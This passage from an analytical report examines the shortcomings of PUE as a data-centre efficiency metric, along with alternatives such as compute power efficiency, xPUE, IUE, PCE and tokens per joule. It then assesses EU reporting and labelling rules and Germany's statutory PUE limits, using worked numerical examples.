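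Another weakness is that PUE, CUE and WUE all divide by IT energy, so they can rise when a site cuts IT waste. The earlier site switched off 4 MW of idle servers and cut its total power from 11.5 to 7.3 MW. At 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, its annual emissions would fall from 40,300 to 25,600 tons, but its CUE would rise from 0.46 to 0.49. The Global Taskforce advises operators to consider absolute values as well as ratios, and here only the absolute values show that the site has improved.

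## Which metrics would score the whole facility, including its computing?

Engineers have proposed many alternatives to PUE. A 2017 paper mentioned in Rodriguez's Nvidia blog post *Dial It In* lists nearly three dozen data-centre efficiency metrics. Those meant to cover the computing as well as the building can rank the same two sites in opposite orders.

### Comparing two 100 MW sites

Suppose two data centres each draw 100 MW. Site A has the more efficient building, but its servers lose a lot of electricity in fans and power supplies, and they use only 40% of their computing capacity on average. Site B has a less efficient building, but its servers lose less electricity and use 60% of their capacity.

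| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| IT equipment power | 90.9 MW | 80.0 MW |
| ITUE | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| TUE | 1.32 | 1.31 |
| Power reaching compute components | 75.8 MW | 76.2 MW |
| Utilisation | 40% | 60% |
| Compute power efficiency | 0.36 | 0.48 |

A has the better PUE. B is ahead on TUE, which includes losses inside the servers, but only by 0.01. An operator can change PUE by more than that by moving the IT meter, so the two sites are effectively tied. B leads clearly in the last row.

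Compute power efficiency (CPE) is a simple extension of PUE:

CPE = utilisation ÷ PUE

He (2021), in *How Can Datacenters Join the Smart Grid to Address the Climate Crisis?*, credits this metric to Malone and Belady, who also wrote the 2006 paper on PUE. The highest possible score is 1.0, for a site with no overhead and fully used servers. To calculate the score, an operator needs the two PUE readings and the average server utilisation.

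CPE fixes one of PUE's worst faults, because it improves when an operator switches off idle servers. When the site in the earlier example did this, its PUE worsened from 1.15 to 1.22. If average utilisation rose from 36% to 60% at the same time, CPE would improve from 0.31 to 0.49.

He describes CPE as the fraction of energy that goes to computing, but that would be true only if idle servers used no electricity. The servers that trained BLOOM drew about 37% as much power when idle as when training. If such a server were busy 40% of the time, it would use about 64% of its energy while working. CPE is therefore better read as an index than as a share of energy.

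He also calls CPE a sensitive indicator, and compares a site with a PUE of 2.0 and a CPE of 10% to one with a PUE of 1.6 and a CPE of 50%. Those figures imply utilisations of 20% and 80%, so utilisation accounts for a factor of 4 in the fivefold difference in CPE, and PUE for a factor of only 1.25.

That makes the definition of utilisation crucial, and He's thesis describes several. One divides a processor's current speed by its maximum speed, and another measures the share of time the processor is busy. A processor that works at half speed for a whole hour scores 50% by the first definition and 100% by the second, so the choice of definition could double a site's CPE.

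Some operators use electricity use as a proxy for computing work. One such measure, IT power utilisation, is the average power that IT equipment draws over a year, divided by the most it could draw. Rahkonen (2026) tested this measure in *IT power utilization thresholds can incentivize server efficiency*, using data for 137 server configurations with 2023 processors. Configurations with power-saving features switched on were much more likely to fall below a threshold of 55%, although they did more work per watt.

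For example, two servers might do the same work at 40% of their capacity, but one draws 20% of its maximum power when idle and the other draws 50%. If power rises steadily with work, the first has a power utilisation of 52% and the second 70%, so the first fails the test even though it uses less electricity.

Even a well-defined utilisation figure can't show whether the work was useful. If a quarter of B's busy time went to dummy calculations or to repeating work after failures, its useful utilisation would be 45% and its CPE would fall to 0.36, the same as A's.

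### How much useful work per kilowatt-hour?

Data centre energy productivity (DCeP) is closer to what most people mean by efficiency:

DCeP = useful work ÷ total facility energy

An operator who already knows the work done per kilowatt-hour of IT energy can divide it by PUE to get DCeP. The difficult part is the numerator, useful work. Uptime Institute (2025) reports that Green Grid members considered a "useful work" metric alongside PUE in early meetings. They voted on a list of their proposals, but none came close to adoption.

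Rodriguez explains part of why useful computing work is hard to measure. The computer industry usually counts low-level operations, such as processor instructions or calculations, but users care about the finished result, and what counts as useful is "somewhat subjective". A streaming company and a weather centre would choose different units, such as films and forecasts, with no obvious way to convert one into the other.

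Davis (2025), in *AI's growth calls for useful IT efficiency metrics*, describes a version that operators can calculate now:

Work per unit of energy = work capacity × average utilisation ÷ energy

Work capacity here is the number of floating-point operations the servers could perform each second (FLOPS). The Green Grid has published a method for calculating the capacity of ordinary servers, and the Uptime Institute has proposed one for servers with accelerators.

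This metric could reverse the ranking of the two sites. Suppose A has newer chips with a total capacity of 10 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second), and B has older ones with a capacity of 5. At 40% utilisation A runs at 4 exaFLOPS, and at 60% B runs at 3. Both sites draw 100 MW, so A does a third more calculation for the same electricity. CPE still puts B well ahead, because it counts how busy the chips are but not how much calculation they do.

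Davis expresses the result in trillions of FLOPS per megawatt-hour, but FLOPS is already a rate, floating-point operations per second. If a site ran steadily, its score for one month would be 12 times its score for a year, because the rate would stay the same while the energy added up. Operators should compare periods of equal length, or multiply the rate by the number of seconds in the period to get the total number of operations.

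The score also depends on the precision of the calculations. Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and shorter numbers need less memory and energy. According to Davis, a chip's 4-bit capacity is eight times its 32-bit capacity, and AI calculations typically use 4 bits. The Uptime Institute recommends the 32-bit figure for consistency. If Davis is right, the recommended score would measure a kind of calculation that an AI site seldom performs.

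Davis advises operators to calculate separate scores for ordinary servers, accelerators and storage, and to use them mainly to track one facility over time. That is sensible, but it leaves the whole site without a single score. Belady takes a similar view in Rodriguez's post. He says PUE "has run its course" and calls a performance metric "the holy grail", but would only compare sites that run the same kind of workload.

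### Extending the ratio into the software

The approach in *xPUE* avoids having to define useful work. It follows the electricity past the server's components and into the software, using a ratio at each stage:

sPUE = IT equipment energy ÷ energy used by the computing hardware

vPUE = energy used by the computing hardware ÷ energy used by the hosted software

cPUE = sPUE × vPUE

gPUE = PUE × cPUE

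The first ratio, server PUE, is almost the same as ITUE. The new part is virtual PUE (vPUE). Cloud companies divide physical servers into "virtual machines" that customers rent, and run other programs, called a control plane, to start, stop and supervise these machines. All this uses electricity before a customer's own program does anything, and vPUE counts it as overhead.

If site A had a vPUE of 1.25, its gPUE would be 1.10 × 1.20 × 1.25, or 1.65. Every kilowatt-hour used by customers' programs would require 1.65 kilowatt-hours from the grid. A customer who ran another layer of management software inside the virtual machines, with a vPUE of 1.10, would raise the figure to about 1.82.

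Operators can measure the energy entering a server with a physical meter. *xPUE* recommends this over the server's built-in sensors, which update slowly and aren't very accurate. To split the energy between programs, operators need a software power meter, such as PowerAPI, which *xPUE* uses. PowerAPI estimates each program's power from sensors and activity counters in the processor, so vPUE is less certain than PUE.

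An advantage of the method is that nobody needs access to the whole system. A landlord can publish the building's PUE and a cloud company can publish its cPUE. The customer can then measure the last layer and multiply the three. This works only if each layer's measurement begins where the previous one ends. The same condition caused trouble when researchers multiplied Jaguar's ITUE by its building's PUE.

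Someone must also decide which programs are overhead. A security scanner might be overhead to the customer but an essential service to the cloud company. A customer's program that performs pointless calculations gets the same gPUE as one that does valuable work, so gPUE can reveal waste in the layers beneath a program but not in the program itself.

*xPUE* applies the same idea to carbon by multiplying cPUE by CUE. If CUE divides by IT energy, as The Green Grid defined it, the result is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of software energy. But *xPUE*'s formula for CUE divides by total facility energy, which would leave the building's overhead out of the result.

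### Capacity that a site has but can't use

A data centre can also waste equipment it has paid for. Cooling units, circuit breakers and rack space may run out at different times, and once one does, the site can't add servers, even if it has plenty of the others left.

Wang, Bulut and Seymour (2019), in *Infrastructure Usage Effectiveness (IUE™)*, propose a way to measure this. Work on the metric began at The Green Grid, but a Chinese industry consortium, the Green Gauge Standards Committee, completed and published it. It covers five resources: power delivery, power distribution, cooling generation, cooling flow and rack space. For each one:

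Usage = amount consumed ÷ design capacity

The operator compares these figures with the share of the planned IT load that is in use. Ideally they all match, so a site with 60% of its planned IT load uses 60% of every other resource. Infrastructure usage effectiveness (IUE) is the share of the planned IT load that the site can reach before the first resource runs out.

In one example, a site runs 60% of its planned IT load but already uses all its cooling airflow. It can't grow, so its IUE is 60% and the other 40% of its planned capacity is stranded. In another, the site also runs 60% of its planned IT load but uses 80% of its airflow. If both grow in proportion, the IT load will reach 75% when the airflow runs out, so the IUE is 75%.

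An operator needs manufacturers' capacity figures, excluding spare units for emergencies, and measurements of how much of each resource is in use. Some of the waste comes from mundane details such as the type of electrical connection. Wang and colleagues describe an 8 kW rack that takes up four positions on an electrical panel with one type of connection but only three with another.

The forecast is the weak point, because Wang and colleagues admit that resources often don't grow in proportion to the IT load and that most data centres lack the data to forecast better. In the second example, if the planned IT load is 1,000 kW and the new servers need half as much air per watt as the old ones, the remaining 20% of airflow would support another 300 kW instead of 150 kW, and IUE would be 90%. Liquid-cooled AI servers, which need little air, could change the figure even more.

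IUE also does not measure energy efficiency. A site that is 60% full scores 100% if its resources are in balance, even if its chillers waste energy and its servers are idle.

The Uptime Institute took up the related problem of electrical capacity in March 2026. Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) says that PUE remains essential, but that it doesn't assess how a site allocates its electrical capacity once it has allowed for backup, or how much of that capacity is available for IT. The proposed metric is power and compute effectiveness (PCE). Uptime Institute's *Dr. Rand Talib*, the profile page of one of its analysts, presents PCE as a way to see how much of a site's provisioned power ultimately reaches IT. Pipeline's *Beyond PUE*, a trade article in favour of liquid cooling, describes the ratio like this:

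PCE = power allocated to computing ÷ total power capacity of the site

PCE can differ a lot from what PUE suggests. If a site with a 100 MW grid connection and an annual PUE of 1.10 has 20 MW of overhead on the hottest days and the operator keeps 5 MW in reserve, it can allocate only 75 MW to IT equipment, a PCE of 0.75. Its annual PUE would suggest 91 MW. A cooling system that cut the peak overhead to 12 MW would raise PCE to 0.83 and make room for another 8 MW of servers, even if annual PUE hardly changed.

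To calculate PCE, an operator needs the site's power capacity, its backup rules and the share set aside for IT. These planning figures are convenient, but a server doesn't necessarily use all the power allocated to it. *Beyond PUE* (2026), from the manufacturer Flex, notes that designers have traditionally planned around rated power, which systems rarely draw. A site full of idle servers could therefore have an excellent PCE. Improving PCE also tends to increase total electricity use, because the aim is to fit more servers behind the same grid connection.

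The meaning of PCE isn't settled either. Hyperview's *Enhancing Data Center Efficiency and Sustainability with Power Capacity Effectiveness* (2024) uses the initials for the power a site consumes divided by its installed capacity. If the 100 MW site allocated 75 MW to IT but drew only 60 MW in total, its PCE would be 0.60 by Hyperview's definition and 0.75 by the one based on IT allocation.

Pipeline adds to the confusion by comparing PCE to the number of packages a delivery fleet carries per gallon of fuel, which would be a measure of output, like DCeP. It also says that operators who stay with air cooling in effect burn 60% of their fuel on cooling. If "fuel" here means the site's electricity, that implies a PUE of at least 2.5, the industry average in 2007.

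### Tokens per joule

The token is an obvious candidate for a unit of useful work at AI companies. Chatbots produce text as tokens, and these companies often charge by the token.

Tokens per joule = tokens produced ÷ energy used in joules

A joule is one watt for one second, and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. Energy per token is the inverse of tokens per joule. To score the whole facility, the operator divides the number of tokens by total facility energy, or divides the servers' tokens per joule by PUE.

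Tokens per joule captures much of what PUE misses. It falls if servers sit idle, if their fans use more power, or if an operator runs dummy calculations to keep the grid stable. Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) adds that the figure is easy to convert into cost or carbon per token. But it also warns that an AI cluster's output can vary greatly depending on how people configure and use it.

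Model size is the most obvious reason. A larger model generally performs more calculations per token, so an operator can improve the score by switching to a smaller one without changing the hardware. Models also divide text differently, so the same paragraph may be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another.

Batch size affects tokens per joule because a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. Serving 50 users together spreads the energy of that read across them, but each user may wait longer for an answer. A service that promises quick replies may have to use smaller batches and so produce fewer tokens per joule.

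The length of prompts and responses also affects the score. A model can process a prompt's tokens together, but it normally writes its answer one token at a time, which takes more energy per token. Including prompt tokens in the count therefore raises the score. In a long conversation, each new token also takes more work because the model has to refer back to more text.

Longer answers can also make an inefficient service look efficient. In this hypothetical comparison, two models answer the same set of questions:

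| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per joule | 2 | 1 |
| Tokens per answer | 1,000 | 300 |
| Energy per answer | 500 J | 300 J |
| Correct answers | 60% | 90% |
| Energy per correct answer | 833 J | 333 J |

X produces twice as many tokens per joule, but Y uses 60% less energy for each correct answer. For most users, Y is the more efficient model. Correctness is easy to judge for arithmetic but much harder for a poem or business advice, so the old problem of defining useful work remains.

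Jonathan Koomey, whose group compared operators' water use, suggests a reasonable role for the metric in Rodriguez's post. He would include tokens per joule in a suite of benchmarks for widely used AI workloads, with agreed test procedures. If everyone ran the same model on the same prompts with the same limit on waiting time, the results would be comparable, but only for that test.

### Tokens per watt

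Tokens per watt means little without a period of time, because a watt measures the rate of energy use. A day's tokens divided by average watts would give a figure 24 times as high as an average hour's. Most people who use the phrase presumably mean tokens per second per watt, which equals tokens per joule if the watts are the average power drawn over the same period.

If the watts are the power a site has available, the metric measures something else. SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt*, which explains a metric in the firm's InferenceX benchmark, uses tokens per second per megawatt of provisioned utility power, including power for cooling and delivery. Suppose a site has 10 MW of provisioned power:

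| | Busy hours | Quiet hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 4 million | 2 million |
| Power drawn, including overhead | 8 MW | 5 MW |
| Tokens per joule | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Tokens per second per provisioned watt | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In quiet hours, tokens per joule falls by a fifth and output per provisioned watt by half. The first metric is more useful to someone concerned about electricity use, and the second to a company that can't get a bigger grid connection. Neither reflects where the electricity comes from, and both depend on the model, batch size, response length and answer quality.

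Most companies that promote token metrics sell equipment for AI data centres. Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling systems, argues for tokens per watt in *Why 'tokens per watt' is crucial for measuring AI efficiency* (2025). The company says that PUE confuses people who expect a percentage, and that operators usually record it only weekly or monthly, which lets them choose a favourable reading. The second complaint is about bad reporting rather than the metric itself, since ISO/IEC's definition of PUE uses a full year's energy.

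Nvidia prefers cost per token to calculations per dollar because a cheap GPU with low output can be expensive to use. That is true, but the argument also helps Nvidia sell expensive GPUs. Buyers have good reason to care about both measures, but a lower cost per token doesn't necessarily mean less electricity.

BeBeez's *Are tokens the only data center metric that matter* (2026), a repost of a Datacenter Dynamics article, reports that Schneider Electric's executives relied heavily on token metrics at an event in New York State. All of the company's hypothetical designs for new data centres had a PUE of 1.15 or lower, but their token efficiency varied widely. Manish Kumar, a Schneider Electric executive, got the metric backwards when he told the reporter that a business gets more competitive "the more you reduce the tokens per watt", since a higher figure means greater efficiency.

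The article also cites reports that employees at large technology companies run needless AI tasks to meet internal usage targets. Both metrics would count the tokens from these tasks as output. Serving many such requests might even improve an operator's score, because fuller batches use less energy per token, but it would increase total electricity use without benefiting anyone.

### Putting building, computing and cost in one framework

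*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* organises the existing metrics into three domains rather than choosing a single metric. PUE belongs to physical facility efficiency, tokens per joule to compute and workload efficiency, and the total cost of owning a system to economic and reliability efficiency.

The taxonomy also has six layers, ordered from the power supply to the customer: the grid, the facility, the computing hardware, the network between chips, the software that runs the models, and the economics of the service. Each metric goes into one of the resulting 18 cells. A "Metric Propagation Graph" links metrics that affect each other. For instance, poor cooling can make GPUs less reliable, and a congested network can raise the cost per token.

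*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* states that the metrics don't convert into one another. For example, an analyst can't work out a chip's calculations per watt from a PUE of 1.10, or carbon emissions from a speed benchmark. But the metrics can be combined, and the paper suggests composites such as a cost per token that includes PUE.

A small calculation shows how such a composite might work. Suppose a GPU and its share of the server draw 1,000 W and produce 500 tokens per second. A million tokens take 2,000 seconds and 0.56 kWh of IT energy. With electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and hardware that costs $2 an hour to own, the cost is:

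| | PUE 1.10 | PUE 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 0.61 kWh | 0.69 kWh |
| Cost of electricity | 4.9 cents | 5.6 cents |
| Cost of hardware | 111 cents | 111 cents |
| Emissions at 0.4 kg/kWh | 244 g | 278 g |

The better building saves less than 1 cent per million tokens. Software that made the GPU 10% faster would save about 10 cents, mostly in hardware costs. At these prices, a company that looks only at cost has little reason to care about PUE, although the better building cuts emissions by 12%.

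The framework's main weakness is that it needs data from facility engineers, chip designers, software teams and accountants, who each keep their own figures, often for different periods and different parts of the site. The graph can show that two metrics are connected, but someone still has to measure how strongly. Someone also has to decide how much extra it is worth paying for lower emissions.

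### Why keep PUE?

In *Is PUE Dead?*, Benitez (2025) argues from a landlord's point of view that PUE is worth keeping. He is a sustainability director at Equinix, whose thousands of customers have different goals. He argues that a shoe company's computing presumably helps it sell shoes, but nobody measures "shoes per kilowatt-hour", and token counts are a poor measure of business results.

PUE avoids that argument because it needs only two meter readings. A landlord can also calculate it without monitoring the tenants' computing, which isn't the landlord's to measure. Rahkonen reports that colocation companies have limited knowledge of how tenants use their equipment, and that many tenants have been reluctant to share the data.

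Benitez's argument is weaker where he calls TUE a performance metric, because TUE doesn't require a definition of useful work either. TUE is hard for a landlord to use because it requires readings from inside the tenants' servers.

He recommends using PUE to follow one site over time, and says that a fall from 1.45 to 1.35 must mean the operator has made real improvements, but it might only mean that the building has filled up. A site with 10 MW of IT load, 3 MW of fixed overhead and a further 0.15 MW of overhead per megawatt of IT load has a PUE of 1.45. Adding 5 MW of servers would lower it to 1.35 with no change to the building.

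Benitez also describes the fall in Equinix's average PUE from 1.54 in 2019 to 1.39 in 2024 as an efficiency improvement of about 28%. Overhead per kilowatt-hour of IT energy fell by 28%, but total energy per kilowatt-hour of IT energy fell by only 10%.

Even so, his practical case is strong, and the metrics that cover computing don't meet it:

| Metric | Data needed beyond PUE's two meters | Must people agree on what counts as work? | Can a landlord calculate it alone? |
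|---|---|---|---|
| CPE | Utilisation of all servers | Yes, to define utilisation | No |
| DCeP | Output of every workload | Yes | No |
| gPUE | Power of components and programs | No, only on which software is overhead | No, but each party can measure its part |
| IUE | Capacity and use of five resources | No | Yes |
| PCE | Power capacity and its allocation | No | Yes |
| Tokens per joule | Token counts | Yes, or all tokens count equally | No |

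The two metrics that a landlord can calculate alone, IUE and PCE, don't measure the computing, though they could supplement PUE in deciding whether a site has room for more servers. Of the others, gPUE comes closest to answering Benitez, because a landlord can supply PUE and leave the rest to the tenants. But it can't distinguish useful programs from useless ones.

ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, recommends using several metrics together. *Energy and thermal efficiency*, its advice for AI data centres, lists PUE, CUE and WUE beside The Green Grid's measure of IT work capacity. This is more realistic than replacing PUE, though a landlord would still need its tenants' help to measure IT work capacity.

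The landlord's objection doesn't apply to a company that owns both the building and the servers. Such a company could publish tokens per joule for a named model on a fixed set of prompts, along with the accuracy of the answers and the site's PUE. Google has the data to do this, because it has already measured the energy used by its Gemini prompts, including idle machines and overhead. The measurement would require a test that others could repeat, but not a universal definition of useful work.

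## What happens when laws set limits on PUE?

The European Union makes large data centres report their PUE, and Germany also caps it. A cap can force the owner of a wasteful building to improve it, but it can also penalise an operator who saves electricity inside the servers. Germany's limits are too new to have produced measured results, and its government already wants to loosen them.

### What European operators have to report

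In 2023, the EU revised its Energy Efficiency Directive to require public reporting from data centres with a power demand above 500 kW, according to the European Commission. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) set common rules for the reports, which go into a European database. *Energy-Efficient Data Centres* (2026), a report from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and security databases, lists four metrics that EU rules require: PUE, WUE, the energy reuse factor (ERF) and the renewable energy factor, which is the share of a site's energy that comes from renewable sources.

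The European Commission publishes the results on a dashboard, mainly as totals and averages. The first reports gave an average PUE of 1.36 and an average WUE of 0.58 litres per kilowatt-hour, according to *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI*. Sites above 10 MW had an average PUE of 1.21. The law firm Jones Day (2026), citing the Commission's second technical report from October 2025, reports that only 8% of EU data centres had any heat recovery.

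Reporting doesn't require anyone to improve, but it gives regulators energy totals as well as PUE ratios, and a later law could use both.

### The energy label planned for 2027

The Commission's next step is a label like the ones on fridges, with one grade from A to G for PUE and another for WUE. A March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), gives an A to sites with a PUE of 1.15 or lower, a B up to 1.25 and a C up to 1.35. The average site in the first EU reports would just miss a C, while the average site above 10 MW would get a B.

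*Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a guide by the law firm Linklaters, says the revised July draft makes labels mandatory for sites with at least 500 kW of installed IT power demand, and optional for smaller sites and those still in planning or construction. The database will generate the first labels by 15 August 2027. They will also show each site's energy sources, whether it can adjust its demand to help the grid, and how ready it is to reuse heat.

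The July draft requires operators to measure IT energy at the rack instead of at the PDU. This should make PUEs slightly worse, because losses in the cables between the PDU and the rack no longer count as IT energy, although Linklaters expects PUEs to improve. The change is still good, because it stops operators from choosing whichever measurement point gives the better PUE.

The European Commission published the final text of its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026) on 21 September. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it before it could enter into force, according to the Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

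The Commission is also working on minimum performance standards, which could bring caps to the whole EU. According to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026), a public consultation runs until 14 December 2026 and the Commission plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The supporting study started in early 2026 and runs for 24 months, so the proposal is due before the study ends.

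### Is one scale fair to Finland and Spain?

Technology companies object that the label ignores climate. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) sets out the position of CCIA Europe, a trade association. Data centres in Finland and southern Spain face the same thresholds. The Commission will provide a document that puts each PUE in the context of local weather, but the document won't change the grade.

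The European Commission (2026) says the scheme should make it easier to compare data centres "in a same region". The objection is much weaker within one region. But Linklaters expects investors, lenders and public buyers across the EU to use the labels, and many of them will compare sites in different countries. ISO/IEC's standard forbids such comparisons, partly because of differences in weather.

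CCIA Europe also says that operators who try to improve their water grade may use more energy. The earlier comparison of two cooling systems supports this. The evaporative system, with a PUE of 1.10 and a WUE of 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, would get an A for energy and a G for water. Dry cooling would get a B for energy and an A for water, so an operator who wanted the better pair of grades would choose it, even though it would use 13,140 MWh more electricity a year. This trade-off exists with or without a label, and separate grades for energy and water at least make it visible.

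### Germany's limits

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act dates from 2023 and sets different limits for old and new buildings:

| Data centre | Maximum PUE | From |
|---|---|---|
| Opened before July 2026 | 1.5 | July 2027 |
| Opened before July 2026 | 1.3 | July 2030 |
| Opened in July 2026 or later | 1.2 | Within two years of opening |

The limits apply to a site's annual average. New data centres must also reuse some of their energy. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the minimum share is 10% for sites that open from July 2026, 15% from July 2027 and 20% from July 2028. A site with 10 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.2 draws 12 MW in total, so it would have to reuse 1.2 MW of heat at the 10% minimum and 2.4 MW at the 20% minimum.

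These limits go well beyond EU law. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry's association, points out that the EU directive requires only the reporting and a cost-benefit analysis of heat reuse.

It is hard to tell how far German sites are from the limits, because most don't publish their figures. *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt* (Burtscher, 2026), an article against the government's plans, describes the public register that the economics ministry opened in August. The register names 319 data centres, and another 166 reported anonymously. Burtscher compares these numbers with an estimated 2,000 data centres that should report, but that estimate covers every site with a connection above 100 kW, and the act only applies from 300 kW. The real response rate is probably higher than the comparison suggests.

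Just over a third of the sites already meet future PUE requirements. Another third have a PUE above 1.5 and would fail the 2027 limit. Their average ERF is just under 3%. Burtscher suspects that operators of inefficient sites are less willing to disclose figures in voluntary surveys. If this also applies to the register, the failing share is larger than a third.

### The plan to loosen them

In April 2026 the ministry published a draft amendment that would have raised the limits for existing sites from 1.5 to 1.6 in 2027 and from 1.3 to 1.4 in 2030, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The cabinet approved a revised bill on 24 June. Langer (2026) reports in *EnefG Amendment Eases Data Center Efficiency Rules* that the bill also relaxes the PUE limits, extends deadlines and exempts more small sites. The heat-reuse percentages stay the same, but operators get more flexibility in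 meeting them.

The Bundesregierung's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), presents the changes as part of putting the EU directive into German law, which Germany should have finished by October 2025. Oder (2026) reported in *Anhörung zum Energieeffizienzgesetz* that experts disagreed about the looser rules before a parliamentary hearing in October. Later that month, Burtscher expected the Bundestag to pass the bill in November.

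Bitkom (2026) says the bill only partly corrects impractical rules, and argues that Germany will fall behind internationally without more data centres. Greenpeace and other environmental groups oppose the higher limits.

Burtscher cites a forecast that German data centres will use about 80 terawatt-hours a year by 2045, four times as much as now. If they now use 20 terawatt-hours at an average PUE of 1.4, about 14 of those go to IT equipment. By this rough calculation, raising the PUE of every existing site by 0.1 would add 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, or 7%. That is a lot of electricity, but it is about a fortieth of the forecast growth. The real effect would be smaller because many sites are already below the limits.

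### Savings that a cap would punish

A PUE limit works as intended when the waste is in the building's cooling and power systems. A site with 10 MW of IT load would save 1 MW by cutting its PUE from 1.6 to 1.5, and another 2 MW by reaching 1.3.

A PUE limit works badly when the waste is outside the overhead that PUE measures. The table applies Germany's limit for new sites and the EU's draft grades to examples from earlier sections. In the meter example, the building draws 12.3 MW for 10 MW of IT load.

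| Change | Electricity use | PUE | Meets the 1.2 limit? | EU energy grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off 4 MW of idle servers | −37% | 1.15 to 1.22 | Yes, then no | A to B |
| Replace server fans with liquid cooling | −6% | 1.20 to 1.26 | Yes, then no | B to C |
| Replace evaporative cooling with dry cooling | +14% | 1.10 to 1.25 | Yes, then no | A to B |
| Move the IT meter from the servers to the UPS | None | 1.23 to 1.19 | No, then yes | B to B |

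The operator who switches off idle servers would save more than a third of the site's electricity but exceed the legal PUE limit. Complying again would be fairly easy, since cutting the fixed overhead from 1 MW to 0.9 MW would bring the PUE back to 1.2. Liquid cooling can also meet the limit if warmer water saves enough chiller electricity, but removing the servers' fans doesn't count towards it.

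A limit on PUE alone would also push designers towards evaporative cooling, even where water is scarce.

Germany's heat-reuse requirement can conflict with its PUE limit, because the energy used to pump the heat off-site counts as overhead. The EU's July draft partly addresses this by letting operators subtract the energy they use to upgrade waste heat, which usually means raising its temperature enough for a heating network to use. The resulting PUE is fairer to those operators, but it is no longer strictly total facility energy divided by IT energy.

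### Should the limit apply to the design or the running building?

A limit on measured PUE is a particular problem for landlords, because their PUE depends on how much equipment tenants install and how hard they run it. Suppose a new building has 1 MW of fixed overhead and another 0.05 MW for each megawatt of IT load. Its PUE is 1.15 when tenants use 10 MW, but 1.38 when they use 3 MW. It needs at least 6.7 MW of IT load to meet Germany's limit. A popular site may reach that load within the two years the act allows, but a landlord who later loses a large tenant could break the law without changing anything in the building.

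The ministry's April draft would have solved this by applying the limit for new buildings to the design PUE. Bitkom welcomed the draft's treatment of IT utilisation in new data centres. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the effects of automated systems, wanted the government to keep the measured figure. The research institute Öko-Institut called the draft's changes a clear step backwards and said they created false incentives in some cases. The cabinet's bill dropped the design approach, which Gleiss Lutz thinks would have given operators more stable rules.

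Singapore has a national PUE target, not a legal limit on each site. In its 2024 Green Data Centre Roadmap, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority set a target for all data centres in the country to reach a PUE of 1.3 or lower at full IT load within ten years. A PUE of 1.3 is harder to achieve in Singapore's hot, humid climate than it would be in Germany.

Calculating PUE at a fixed load removes the penalty for switching off idle servers. The German example site would have a PUE of 1.15 at full load whether or not the operator switched off the 4 MW. But a building could then meet the target on paper and run half empty for years with oversized chillers. A regulator could avoid both problems by measuring a running site's overhead and comparing it with what an efficient building would use at the same IT load. That would require a reference curve for each type of building and climate,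 and operators would dispute each one.

The April draft also removed operators' duty to tell customers how much energy they use each year. AlgorithmWatch and Öko-Institut both objected. The removal may matter more than the argument over design values, because an annual energy figure might give a tenant a reason to switch off an idle server, which a PUE limit does not.

### Do good scores encourage growth?

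In July 2026 the legal scholars Daria Onitiu, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt published a broader criticism of the EU's approach. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* argues that PUE and WUE can make data centres look efficient while their total use of electricity and water grows. The paper calls this the "efficiency paradox" and builds it up in steps:

- Both metrics divide by IT energy, so an operator can't improve them just by making the servers more efficient.
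- Better scores therefore depend on the cooling and other infrastructure, where each further improvement is smaller than the last.
- To keep reporting gains, the operator refits the site for denser and more powerful AI hardware, which increases its total consumption and the strain on local grids and water supplies.

The paper is right about the ratios, and the long plateau in average PUE fits its point about shrinking gains. The last step of its argument is much weaker. Its graph of the paradox is illustrative, with no dates on the time axis, and it gives no example of a company that expanded a site to improve its score. Companies build larger AI data centres because they want to sell or use the computing. An operator that already has a PUE of 1.1 can also stop trying to lower it.

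Taking on much more AI work without improving infrastructure usually lowers a site's PUE at first, because the site spreads its fixed overhead over more IT load. The paper also suggests that scores could worsen in this situation, but that would happen only if the extra heat forced the site to use less efficient cooling.

A legal limit makes the paradox more plausible than a reporting requirement does. The site that had a PUE of 1.22 after switching off its idle servers could meet the 1.2 limit by switching 0.7 MW of them back on. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the wasted electricity would cost about half a million dollars a year. Most operators would do better to reduce overhead, but one that couldn't do so quickly would have a reason to waste power.

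The paper's central complaint holds even without the paradox, because a better PUE can't offset rapid growth. ManagEnergy says the EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity. If IT load tripled and the average PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.15, enough for an A, total electricity use would still rise to about 2.5 times its current level, compared with 3 times without the improvement. The improvement would be worthwhile, but anyone who saw only the grades would think the sector's footprint had shrunk.

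The Commission answers that the scheme is meant to make energy use transparent, improve policy and purchasing, and encourage designs that need less energy and water. It was never meant to limit growth, which the EU wants. This is a fair defence of the label, but it leaves total consumption to other policies.

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt would keep PUE, but they want operators to show the trade-offs between PUE and WUE, regulators to judge improvements against a baseline that includes local water stress, and both to track over time whether growth cancels out the gains. Tracking growth would be fairly easy, because the EU's database already collects energy totals. A label that showed a site's annual electricity use beside its grade, with the change since the previous year, would address much of the criticism.

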